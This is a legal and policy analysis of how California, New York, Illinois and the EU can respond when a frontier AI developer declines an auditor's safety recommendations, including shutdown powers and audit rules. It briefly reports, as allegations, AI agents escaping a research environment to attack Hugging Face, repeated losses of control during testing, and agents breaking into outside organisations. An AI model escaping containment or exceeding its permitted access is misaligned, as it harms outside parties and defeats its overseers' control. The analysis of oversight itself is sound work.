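Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet from a research environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days.

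The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance (roughly, a condition that endangers the community at large). It does not cite SB 53. One reason may be that law's high threshold for incidents. CalMatters notes that developers have to report only those that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe.

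Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles a deviation finding, and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak to contain the models, which resembles an adequacy finding. He can act on the second allegation without a numerical standard from the Legislature, but he must persuade a judge that the testing endangered the public or that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. That is easier to argue after an attack than when a filter is weak but nobody has yet exploited it.

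The possible remedies go well beyond the penalty in SB 53. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, a judge could impose specific safeguards, much like a regulator that can issue binding orders.

Bonta's outline of the case mentions no audit report, and he has had trouble getting information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. The complaint also claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refuses to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the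 company had investigated the problem extensively and openly, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

If an IVO had inspected OpenAI's testing environment in the spring and the company had declined to isolate it better, Bonta could have used a single document to show what OpenAI knew. An audit that found the environment adequate might have helped OpenAI instead.

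### From SB 1047 to the November report

California came close to requiring audits two years earlier. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required the largest developers to undergo third-party audits and take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harms. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, developers would also have needed the ability to fully shut down a model before they began training it. SB 1047 would not have made auditors' recommendations binding, but a developer that refused to follow one would have had to defend that decision under the bill's duty of care, which would have applied regardless of what the developer's own framework promised.

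SB 1047's liability was narrower than its critics sometimes suggested. Stein and Harris point out that companies would have been liable only for harms involving mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that he called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public.

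He returned to several of the same ideas after the attacks of summer 2026. His September order told the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- placing IVOs inside large developers' labs for periodic audits
- having IVOs verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which IVOs would test
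- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control

None of the four concerns what should happen when a developer disagrees with an IVO.

The agency's report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", is dated the day of that deadline, and Newsom released it two days later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the report's main proposal as baseline standards written by the state, with independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The September order had instead asked about verification under standards that an IVO considered adequate. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and have enough access to the models to carry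 them out.

IVOs would also give regulators unredacted findings, which the Illinois Act does not. California officials could read Finding B in full and ask the developer why it declined the recommendation.

According to CalMatters, the report also proposes licensing IVOs and revoking the licence of any that lose their independence or technical competence. More tentatively, it suggests having state officials assign the auditors. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them. If state officials assigned auditors, a developer could not replace one for repeating an unwelcome recommendation.

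### Declining a recommendation short of an emergency

Neither the Governor's list of proposals nor the longer one from CalMatters includes a requirement that developers follow an IVO's recommendation or explain why they declined it. The only response to a refusal in either list is an emergency shutdown, for a developer that will not contain a dangerous system. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more capable AI, but that power would not help with a skipped filter test or a weak filter.

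Mandatory standards could still make many refusals illegal, depending partly on whether legislators require developers to undergo verification or to pass it. The Governor's summary uses "undergo". If the law required only that, the hypothetical developer could let an IVO test its filter, receive Finding B and release the model the next day. If the law required a pass before release, the IVO could block the release until the filter improved. As with a duty to correct, the developer would need a way to appeal.

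Finding A would be simple to handle if the state standard required a filter test before each release. The developer could not avoid the test by deleting the promise from its own framework, as it can in Illinois. The published summaries do not make clear what penalty would apply, and one on the scale of SB 53's would matter little to a company of this size.

Finding B would depend on the wording of the standard. Three hypothetical versions show how much:

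| If the state standard said... | Would the weak filter violate it? | What the state would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The filter must stop at least 99 of 100 dangerous requests in a specified test | Yes | That it stopped only 90 |
| The developer must have effective safeguards against biological misuse | Perhaps | That stopping 90 is not effective, given the developer's other safeguards |
| The developer must test its safeguards and record the results | No | There would be no violation to prove, because the developer did both |

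The first version is the easiest to enforce but the most likely to go out of date. Attackers change their methods, and a developer might train its filter to do well on the specified test without making it much better at stopping real attackers. Leaving the test procedure to IVOs could make it easier to update. But if the state wrote the second version and an IVO chose the 99 percent pass mark, the developer would probably argue that a private company had made the rule. The state could reduce that problem by approving each IVO's procedure before anyone used it.

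### Emergency shutdown orders

The proposed shutdown power is much stronger than anything in Illinois, but it addresses a different problem. UA.News reports that officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

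Al Bayan's *California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from the Companies*, an Arabic account of the report, adds that the developer would have first responsibility for containing a problem. The state would step in only if the company could not or would not act in an exceptional case, such as a threat to lives or a major cyberattack.

A filter that stops 90 of 100 dangerous requests would probably not meet this test by itself, because it makes a catastrophe more likely but not imminent. If investigators discovered that a group had got past the filter and was assembling a weapon, the state could act, but the least restrictive measure might be to close the group's accounts or temporarily block certain biology questions. Once police had dealt with the group, officials would have to lift the order, and the developer could return to the filter that its auditor had criticised.

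The shutdown system is a partial exception. CalMatters reports that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, and Al Bayan says that independent bodies would test the procedures regularly. A demonstration either works or fails, so an auditor who found that a model kept running after a shutdown command would have a much firmer standard than the auditor of the biological filter. A developer that declined to fix the fault could not make the required demonstration, and the state would have a strong reason to pursue the refusal because its own emergency orders would depend on the same system. Even a good system would have limits, though, because models already running on outside servers are hard to turn off, according to the report.

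### Legislation after the report

The report has no legal force, and California cannot yet order the kind of shutdown it describes. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, when they return to Sacramento. In September Newsom raised the possibility of a special session on AI safety, but much of the work will fall to his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

Becerra has said he will move quickly with the Legislature to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong, and shutdown authority is for emergencies, so a bill limited to those two subjects would leave a developer as free as it is now to decline its auditor's advice about a weak filter. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will not be in the Legislature to broaden such a bill, because he has won a seat in Congress, where he has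 promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

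## New York: how far a regulator can go by making rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives a new office the power to make rules about frontier AI but does not require audits. After the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the office could try to make rules requiring developers to undergo audits, respond to audit findings or meet safety standards. New York's courts have struck down rules that exceeded regulators' authority, including a well-known limit on the size of sugary drinks.

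### What the RAISE Act requires

The final text, which the New York State Senate published as Senate Bill 8828, is similar to the Illinois Act but does not require an audit. It has the same size thresholds, and large developers have much the same duties to follow a published frontier AI framework and report on their models and internal risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and renew their disclosure statements every two years rather than every year.

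An office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, administers the Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives its full name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The office is still small; Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September.

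Like the Illinois agency, DIGIT can fine developers only over disclosure statements and unpaid fees. For anything more serious, the Attorney General has to sue. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois, but they cover only four of the five failures penalized there, leaving out failure to have an audit. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

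New York could still benefit from another state's audits. The hypothetical developer will probably use one framework everywhere, and from 2028 it must publish a redacted version of its Illinois audit report. If that report contains Finding A, the skipped test, James's office can read it and sue for a breach of the same promise in New York. The state's Executive Law also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business, and the RAISE Act preserves existing remedies. A court might therefore order a developer that kept skipping promised tests to run them. The weak filter in Finding B breaks no promise and would not support either kind of case.

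### How the audit clause disappeared

The Act does not require any audits. A developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess risks and mitigations, but it could satisfy that requirement by saying that it hires outside evaluators when it considers them useful. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* correctly describes external audits as something that Illinois adds.

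The bill required audits when legislators introduced it in March 2025. Opponents objected to its "annual independent audits" in a letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Legislators later amended the bill to remove the duty to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Open States lists amended versions of the Senate bill on 3 and 9 June, and the Senate passed it on 12 June.

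The version that passed still required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* adds that developers could not release a model they had determined would create such a risk. An auditor's report on a weak filter would have been useful evidence under either provision.

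Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, but only after negotiating a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes a newly signed law. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the whole article before it took effect and replaced it with a text much closer to California's SB 53. The new text omits the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

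### DIGIT's power to make rules

The rulemaking power is in section 1429 of the Act, which authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". If they would help safety and transparency, the office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements", such as providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, or sending frameworks to the office.

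DIGIT therefore has a fairly clear basis for asking developers for more information, but a weaker one for telling them what to do about their models, since it would have to connect each new duty to one already in the Act.

A second difficulty is that the list of violations that carry penalties doesn't include breaking one of DIGIT's rules. A developer that failed to send a document required by a rule could probably still face a penalty, because the list covers documents required "under this article". But breaking a rule on filter strength would not clearly fall under any of the four items, so the Attorney General might have to rely on the Executive Law instead.

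Rules can also narrow a law, as New York City's rules did with its audit law for hiring software. But DIGIT would have to add to the law to help when a developer declines an auditor's recommendation.

### The smoking and soda cases

In New York, an agency may fill in the details of a policy that the legislature has chosen, but it may not choose the policy. The leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, struck down the Public Health Council's ban on smoking in many indoor places. The council had made the ban under a statute that let it deal with matters affecting public health. The court accepted that smoking was a serious health problem and that the statute was valid, but it objected to how the council had used its power, and gave four reasons.

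In 2014 the same court applied them to New York City's Board of Health, which had banned restaurants, cinemas and similar businesses from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces. The court ruled against the board by four votes to two.

| The court's question | Smoking rules, 1987 | Soda rule, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency balance competing social goals for itself? | Yes. It exempted bars and small restaurants for economic rather than health reasons | Yes. It weighed health against personal choice and the cost to businesses |
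| Did it start with a clean slate? | Yes. The statute gave it little guidance on where to restrict smoking | Yes. Legislators had set no policy on portion sizes for it to fill in |
| Had legislators tried and failed to agree? | Yes. They had considered about 40 bills since passing a limited smoking law in 1975 | Yes. State and city legislators had considered other measures against sugary drinks without passing them |
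| Did the rules depend on the agency's expertise? | No. They involved little technical knowledge of health | The court did not need to rely on this question |

The court said in the soda case that these questions are guidelines and that a judge need not weigh them equally. Agencies sometimes win. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), the court upheld limits on how much state money health providers could spend on executives' pay, because the limits helped direct that money to the purposes the Legislature had chosen. It struck down a related limit that also counted money from other sources. A court could uphold some of DIGIT's rules and reject others from the same package.

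### A rule requiring an audit

A rule requiring every large developer to hire an annual auditor would probably fail. DIGIT could argue that an audit helps implement the duty to follow a framework, since somebody has to check that developers do so. But the Legislature already chose ways of checking, including public reports and lawsuits by the Attorney General, and an audit would be an expensive addition. DIGIT would also have to decide how often to require audits, who should do them and whether to exempt smaller companies. The Public Health Council lost partly because it had made similar choices about smoking.

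The deleted audit clause makes this worse, because a court can use a bill's history as evidence of how far legislators meant to go. If they considered annual audits and removed them, an office that required them by rule would seem to be reversing that decision. The history would count against the rule under the court's third question and also make it harder to read an audit duty into the general words of Section 1429.

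The evidence is not conclusive, because legislators drop clauses for many reasons. Some may have thought the market for auditors was not ready, and been happy for a regulator to return to the subject later. DIGIT could add that the original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had no section on rulemaking, so legislators were not deciding what a future office could require when they removed the audit. But when they gave an office rulemaking power nine months later, the additions they named were about reporting and publication.

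Senator Andrew Gounardes apparently thought audits needed legislation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which he introduced in May 2026, would require annual verification by a third party. The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its public statements matched the findings, and whether it had redacted too much. State officials could inspect the unredacted report on request, which the Illinois Act does not allow. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by DIGIT.

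The verifier would also report where the framework needs more "clarity and detail" to make compliance easier to assess. For Finding B, the verifier could point out that the framework has no pass mark for the filter, but the developer would not have to add one. The bill penalises a developer for failing to comply with the verification section, but that section does not require the developer to act on the report or reply to it.

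If the bill became law, DIGIT would have a better basis for filling that gap. The bill directs it to set the minimum information that a verifier must include in a report, and it could reasonably include the status of every problem from the year before. For now both versions of the bill are in committee, the Senate's since 15 May, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026), and the Assembly's since 29 July, according to FastDemocracy's *A 11636* (2026). New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill if it had not passed by then.

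### A rule requiring a written answer

DIGIT would have a much better chance with a rule requiring developers to respond to findings. Since it probably cannot require an audit, the rule would have to apply to reports that developers already receive. For example, it might require a developer that receives an outside assessment of its framework or mitigations to send DIGIT, within 60 days, a list of the findings and, for each one, either its plan or its reasons for doing nothing.

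This is close to the "additional reporting" the Act mentions. DIGIT would only ask what the developer had decided, not decide how safe a model must be. The rule would cover the Illinois audit from 2028. It might also cover assessments by the new state-backed centre at Binghamton University, which The Paypers reports will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks.

A developer could reasonably object that the Act says DIGIT "may consider" extra reporting, which is a strange way to grant a power to require it, although the first sentence of Section 1429 probably grants that power. The developer could also argue that the Legislature rejected reporting on audits along with the audits themselves, because the original bill mentioned redactions to an "audit report". It might also object on constitutional grounds to having to explain itself, especially if DIGIT published the answers.

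If the rule survives, the developer that received Findings A and B could no longer silently ignore them, because not answering would probably count as failing to send a required document. It could answer Finding B by writing that it considers 90 percent sufficient, given its other safeguards. DIGIT could not reject that reason just because it disagreed, but it could require a complete answer that included the test result, the other safeguards the developer was relying on and the name of the executive who made the decision. If the developer had not tested those other safeguards, it would have to say so or risk making a misleading statement.

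The answer could also be franker than a public document. The Act's permission to redact applies to documents that developers publish, so DIGIT could ask for an unredacted answer. Developers would worry about leaks. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. A new kind of document would be exempt only if it fit one of the state's general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets and for information that could endanger someone's life or safety.

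In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This might eventually benefit other states by, for example, letting Illinois officials read in New York's files what developers had redacted from Illinois audit reports.

Developers might seek fewer voluntary evaluations if each one came with a list of questions from the state. DIGIT could reduce that risk by limiting the rule to audits that a law requires.

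### A minimum standard for mitigations

A numerical pass mark for biological-misuse filters, such as 99 percent, would be the most useful rule for Finding B, but also the one a court would be most likely to strike down.

DIGIT would have to decide how much inconvenience to accept for more safety. A filter that stops more dangerous requests will usually block more legitimate researchers too, and the Act does not specify how to balance the two. A developer must describe how it handles mitigations and how it reviews their adequacy, but the Act sets no standard of adequacy for DIGIT to define in detail. One of the Act's opening findings states that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but this is a statement of purpose that the Legislature did not turn into a duty.

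The legislative history supports a minimum standard for safeguards even less than it supports an audit requirement. Legislators removed the audit requirement from a bill, but they enacted the duty to have appropriate safeguards and then repealed it. A minimum standard would restore a stricter version of a duty they deliberately removed from the law.

DIGIT's best argument would be expertise, since measuring a filter is much more technical than choosing which restaurants to exempt from a smoking ban. But the court struck down the soda rule without ruling on expertise, and DIGIT, which made its first full-time hire in September 2026, would need to show that it has expertise. A "kill switch" requirement would face the same problems. Hochul has said the state could require one, according to Spangler, but asking the Legislature would be much safer than relying on DIGIT's present powers.

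DIGIT could try a more modest rule. The Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer assesses thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews their adequacy. DIGIT could define "in detail" to include, for each important mitigation, the test the developer uses and the result it considers adequate. Each developer would choose its own passing result. This looks much more like filling in the details of a statute, and a developer that left out this information would face the penalty for failing to publish a compliant document.

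The effect on Finding B would depend on the target the developer set. If it wrote 95 percent, a filter that stopped only 90 of 100 requests would put it in breach of its own framework, which would be a deviation finding. If it wrote 85 percent, the filter would pass, but customers and journalists could compare 85 with a competitor's 98. A developer might redact the number on safety grounds. Then only DIGIT could make the comparison, and only if it had required the full text. Lowering the number later would probably be a material change, which the developer would have to justify in public, as in Illinois. Developers could still set low targets, but they could no longer avoid Finding B by setting none.

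### Illinois and the limits of guidance

Illinois requires audits, but the frontier AI sections of its Act do not expressly authorise the state's emergency management agency to make rules. The agency makes binding rules on other subjects, such as radiation safety, under statutes that assign it those subjects. Its general emergency powers concern preparing for and responding to disasters, so they would be an awkward basis for a rule about answering a routine audit. Illinois courts also recognise powers that an agency reasonably needs to carry out its express duties. Those powers probably cover the form of the disclosure statement, but a duty to carry out an auditor's recommendations would be a large addition.

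The agency could instead publish guidance, for example asking auditors to number their recommendations and developers to answer each one within 60 days. Many companies would probably comply, particularly if their competitors did, but the agency could not penalise those that refused.

Both states restrict agencies from using guidance in place of a rule. Under the Illinois Administrative Procedure Act, a general statement that implements or prescribes law or policy is a rule, with limited exceptions, so the agency would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments before relying on it. A legislative committee also reviews proposed rules and can block any it considers a serious threat to the public interest.

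New York's courts consider both what an agency calls a policy and how the agency uses it. In *Schwartfigure v. Hartnett* (1994), the state's labour commissioner had a fixed policy of withholding half of a person's unemployment benefits to recover earlier overpayments. The Court of Appeals held that this policy was a rule and was invalid because the commissioner had not followed the procedure for making one. If DIGIT published a "recommended" pass mark of 99 percent and then treated every lower result as a violation, it would be open to the same objection.

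Guidance is safer when it explains an existing duty. According to National Law Review, the Department of Financial Services has told developers to file their internal-use risk summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Act already requires a summary every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, so the guidance mostly clarifies a deadline. A developer could also bind itself to DIGIT's guidance by promising in its framework to follow it.

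### California's rules on cybersecurity audits

The California Privacy Protection Agency has gone further by rule than DIGIT probably could, because its statute already provided for audits. Proposition 24, which voters approved in 2020, directed the agency to require annual cybersecurity audits of businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk. The agency also had to define the scope of the audits and ensure they were thorough and independent. The proposition did not specify what a business should do about the results.

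The agency's rules took effect on 1 January 2026. An audit report must describe the gaps and weaknesses that the auditor considers a risk to personal information, and document the business's plan for addressing them, including when it will resolve them. For example, if the auditor of a large AI company finds that some employees can reach customers' conversations with only a password, the company can't leave the finding unanswered, because it has to put a plan and a date in the report. Businesses with annual revenue above $100 million must finish their first audits by 1 April 2028.

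The agency added the plan and the timetable on its own, but it can easily defend both as part of a thorough audit. They are also weaker than a duty to correct. The business certifies to the agency each year that it has completed the audit, but does not routinely submit the report. The audit rules set no separate penalty for missing a date in the plan. A company that missed one could still be found in breach of California's general duty to keep personal information reasonably secure, and its own plan could be used as evidence against it.

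Earlier drafts were stricter. A 2023 draft would have required a business that had not fully complied with the audit rules to tell the agency so, describe the failure and give a date for correcting it. The final rules require only a certificate of completion. A later draft gave a company's board a larger role in overseeing the audit, but the final rules let senior executives do most of that oversight.

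The most important cut was in the agency's related rules on privacy risk assessments. Proposition 24 says these assessments should have the "goal" of restricting or prohibiting the use of personal information when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. The agency's November 2024 draft turned that goal into a prohibition. Business groups and some legislators complained that the wider package of rules exceeded the agency's mandate, and in 2025 the agency changed the prohibition back into a goal, though no court had ordered it to. A business must still carry out the assessment and record the result, but the rules no longer directly forbid it from going ahead when the risks outweigh the benefits.

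## The EU AI Act: a power to order mitigations

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, test general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and request stronger mitigations. It does not require annual audits of these models. A developer does not break the Act simply by declining an outside evaluator's recommendation. But if the Commission examines the model and requests the same fix, it can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for refusing again.

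### A duty to mitigate

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a highly capable model will cause large-scale harm in the EU. Article 55 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*) requires developers to test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must also report serious incidents, protect their models against cyberattacks, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

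The duty to mitigate in Article 55 applies whatever the developer's framework promises, so a developer cannot escape it by deleting a commitment from the framework. The frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York have no equivalent duty. However, Article 55 does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk. The developer that received Finding B, the weak filter, would say that it has mitigated the risk because the filter stops 90 of 100 dangerous requests.

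### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can demonstrate compliance with Article 55 by following an approved code of practice. The current one, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is voluntary, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. Each signatory promises to state in its safety framework what level of risk it considers acceptable, assess a model against that level before release, and add mitigations if the risk is too high.

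Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The first of two exceptions is for a model that the developer can show is comparably safe to one that has already passed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If the company demonstrates that the largest is safe and applies similar mitigations to a smaller one, the smaller one may not need a separate outside evaluation.

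The second exception covers developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. This exception could matter for some time, because the qualifications are not settled. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that its AI Office, which supervises these models, was still asking experts in June what the requirements should be.

Evaluators under the Code are better placed to make Finding B than an auditor in Illinois. The access they should receive can include the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safety measures, so they can measure the problem themselves. They are less likely to make Finding A, the skipped test, because their job is to test the model rather than check the company's records. The developer checks its own compliance. At least once every 12 months, it must assess whether its framework is adequate and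 whether it has followed the framework, and write a remediation plan if it risks breaking the framework again.

A signatory still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so it can decline the evaluator's advice. But it cannot weaken its framework as easily as it could in Illinois. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update, with an explanation of the changes, within five business days after the update is confirmed, and the new version must be at least state of the art.

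A developer that signs the Code can still face enforcement because, as Samwald and colleagues state, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer that has not signed must show that it meets Article 55 in another adequate way. When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the developer's commitments under the Code, presumably in the developer's favor if the developer kept them.

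### From a declined recommendation to an order

The European Commission's official texts of *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* contain the enforcement powers. The Commission has to establish something different for each:

| Power | What the Commission must establish |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | That it needs the information to assess whether the developer complies with the Act |
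| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | That the information it has is insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Request mitigations (Article 93) | That its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU |
| Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | That this is necessary and appropriate |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | That the developer broke the Act or failed to comply with one of these requests, intentionally or negligently |

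Suppose an outside evaluator reports Finding B in 2028 and the developer declines to strengthen its filter. An employee might tell the Commission through the AI Office's whistleblower tool (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A company that builds products on the model could also complain (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert.

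Under Article 91, the Commission could then demand the evaluator's report and ask why the developer declined the recommendation, without having to show that anything is wrong with the model. In effect, it can impose a comply-or-explain duty on one company at a time, and it can fine the company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

If the Commission finds the explanation unconvincing, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can request access to the model's weights, its source code and anything else the developer's employees can access. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, objected to both powers in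 the draft. It argued that access should be a last resort and that switching off logs could weaken the developer's security. The Commission kept both powers in the final version but limited them to what is necessary for the evaluation.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, but the evaluator who made Finding B might not be suitable. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may therefore receive a second assessment from people it did not hire.

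Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigations only after conducting its own evaluation. The outside evaluator's report can help persuade the Commission to start an evaluation, but cannot replace one. Without an evaluation, the Commission can still request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55.

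Although Article 93 calls it a "request", a developer that refuses can be fined, so it works much like a binding order. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers mitigations in that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This could be very useful when a developer's filter is weak. If the developer promised that the filter would stop 97 of 100 dangerous prompts by a certain date, the promise would set the pass mark its framework lacked, and the Commission could reopen the case if the developer missed it.

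For the hypothetical developer, with its turnover of 20 billion dollars, the maximum fine is 600 million dollars. That is 600 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. It also equals three years of revenue from the new model in the Illinois example. (The Act also has an alternative maximum of 15 million euros, which applies if it is higher than 3 percent of turnover. It matters only for developers with a turnover below 500 million euros.)

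The Commission can also fine a developer for breaching Article 55 without first requesting mitigations. The declined recommendation would help the Commission's case, because a developer warned in writing would struggle to claim it could not have known about the weakness. But the Commission would still have to prove that a filter stopping 90 of 100 requests breached the duty to mitigate.

### Findings A and B under the Act

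Finding B can in principle lead to a binding order, but the Commission would need to show more than the filter's failure rate, because the failures matter little if the model's answers would not help anyone make a biological weapon. The experts would have to test what the model can do without the filter, then measure how many dangerous requests get past all of the developer's safeguards together.

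Suppose they find that the other safeguards catch 5 of the 10 requests that the filter misses, and that the remaining answers would give a trained biologist real help. The Commission could reasonably call this a serious and substantiated concern. The developer could reply that 5 in 100 is low and that a stronger filter would block legitimate researchers. Although the two sides would still disagree about the right number, the developer would have to comply with the Commission's request or risk a fine. The Commission also wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which officials would have to show for the shutdown orders proposed in California.

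If the Commission asked only for "a stronger filter", a token improvement might be enough to comply. The Commission would do better to specify a result and leave the method to the developer, although Article 93 does not make clear how specific a request can be.

The route for Finding A is less direct, because breaking a promise in a framework violates the Illinois Act but does not in itself violate the AI Act. The Commission would have to show that by skipping the filter test, the developer failed to test the model properly under Article 55. The developer might answer that its other tests were sufficient, but this would be harder to defend if it had signed the Code, because signatories promise to carry out the processes in their frameworks.

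Even if the Commission proved a breach, it would have no clear power to order the developer to run the missing test, because its general power to request compliance measures does not extend to Article 55. It could impose a fine, or ask the developer to restrict the model until it had run the test. The simplest option may be for the Commission to run the test itself as part of an evaluation, after which it could request mitigations if the result was bad enough.

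### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It had already been holding informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it says it prefers to try these first and use its formal powers when talks are not enough. In most cases where a developer declines an auditor's recommendation, the Commission would therefore probably start with informal talks.

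The first formal step, requests for information, came quickly. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late for the first requests because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

Accounts also differ on who received which questions. Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv and Mondaq give the figure of 30 for questions about copyright and training data, and describe a separate set of safety questions for some developers of the most advanced models. Their version fits better with Mätzler's account, in which developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

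Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that one of the Commission's safety questions was how developers take outside safety recommendations into account. The Commission also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators. A developer that had quietly set aside an evaluator's advice would therefore have to describe how it handles such advice, and could be fined for a misleading answer.

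The Commission later linked its requests more openly to that summer's security incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations, because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. These may be the August requests rather than new ones, since Virkkunen described them as covering much the same subjects. In September a Commission spokesman pointed out that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

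As far as public reports show, by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation of a model, a request for mitigations or a fine under these powers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the Commission does fine large technology companies under other laws. In July it fined Google 890 million euros under the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to Etailment. But no AI developer has yet tested how the Commission would respond to a refusal under the AI Act.

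### Staff, time and legal challenges

The Commission may not have enough people to evaluate many models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff before the powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. That is well below the hundreds of employees that Stein and colleagues thought a public auditor of advanced AI might need. The AI Office may need fewer people than that, because it can choose which models to examine and can appoint outside experts. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, and etailment reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. Even so, the Commission could probably pursue only a few disputes like the one over Finding B at a time.

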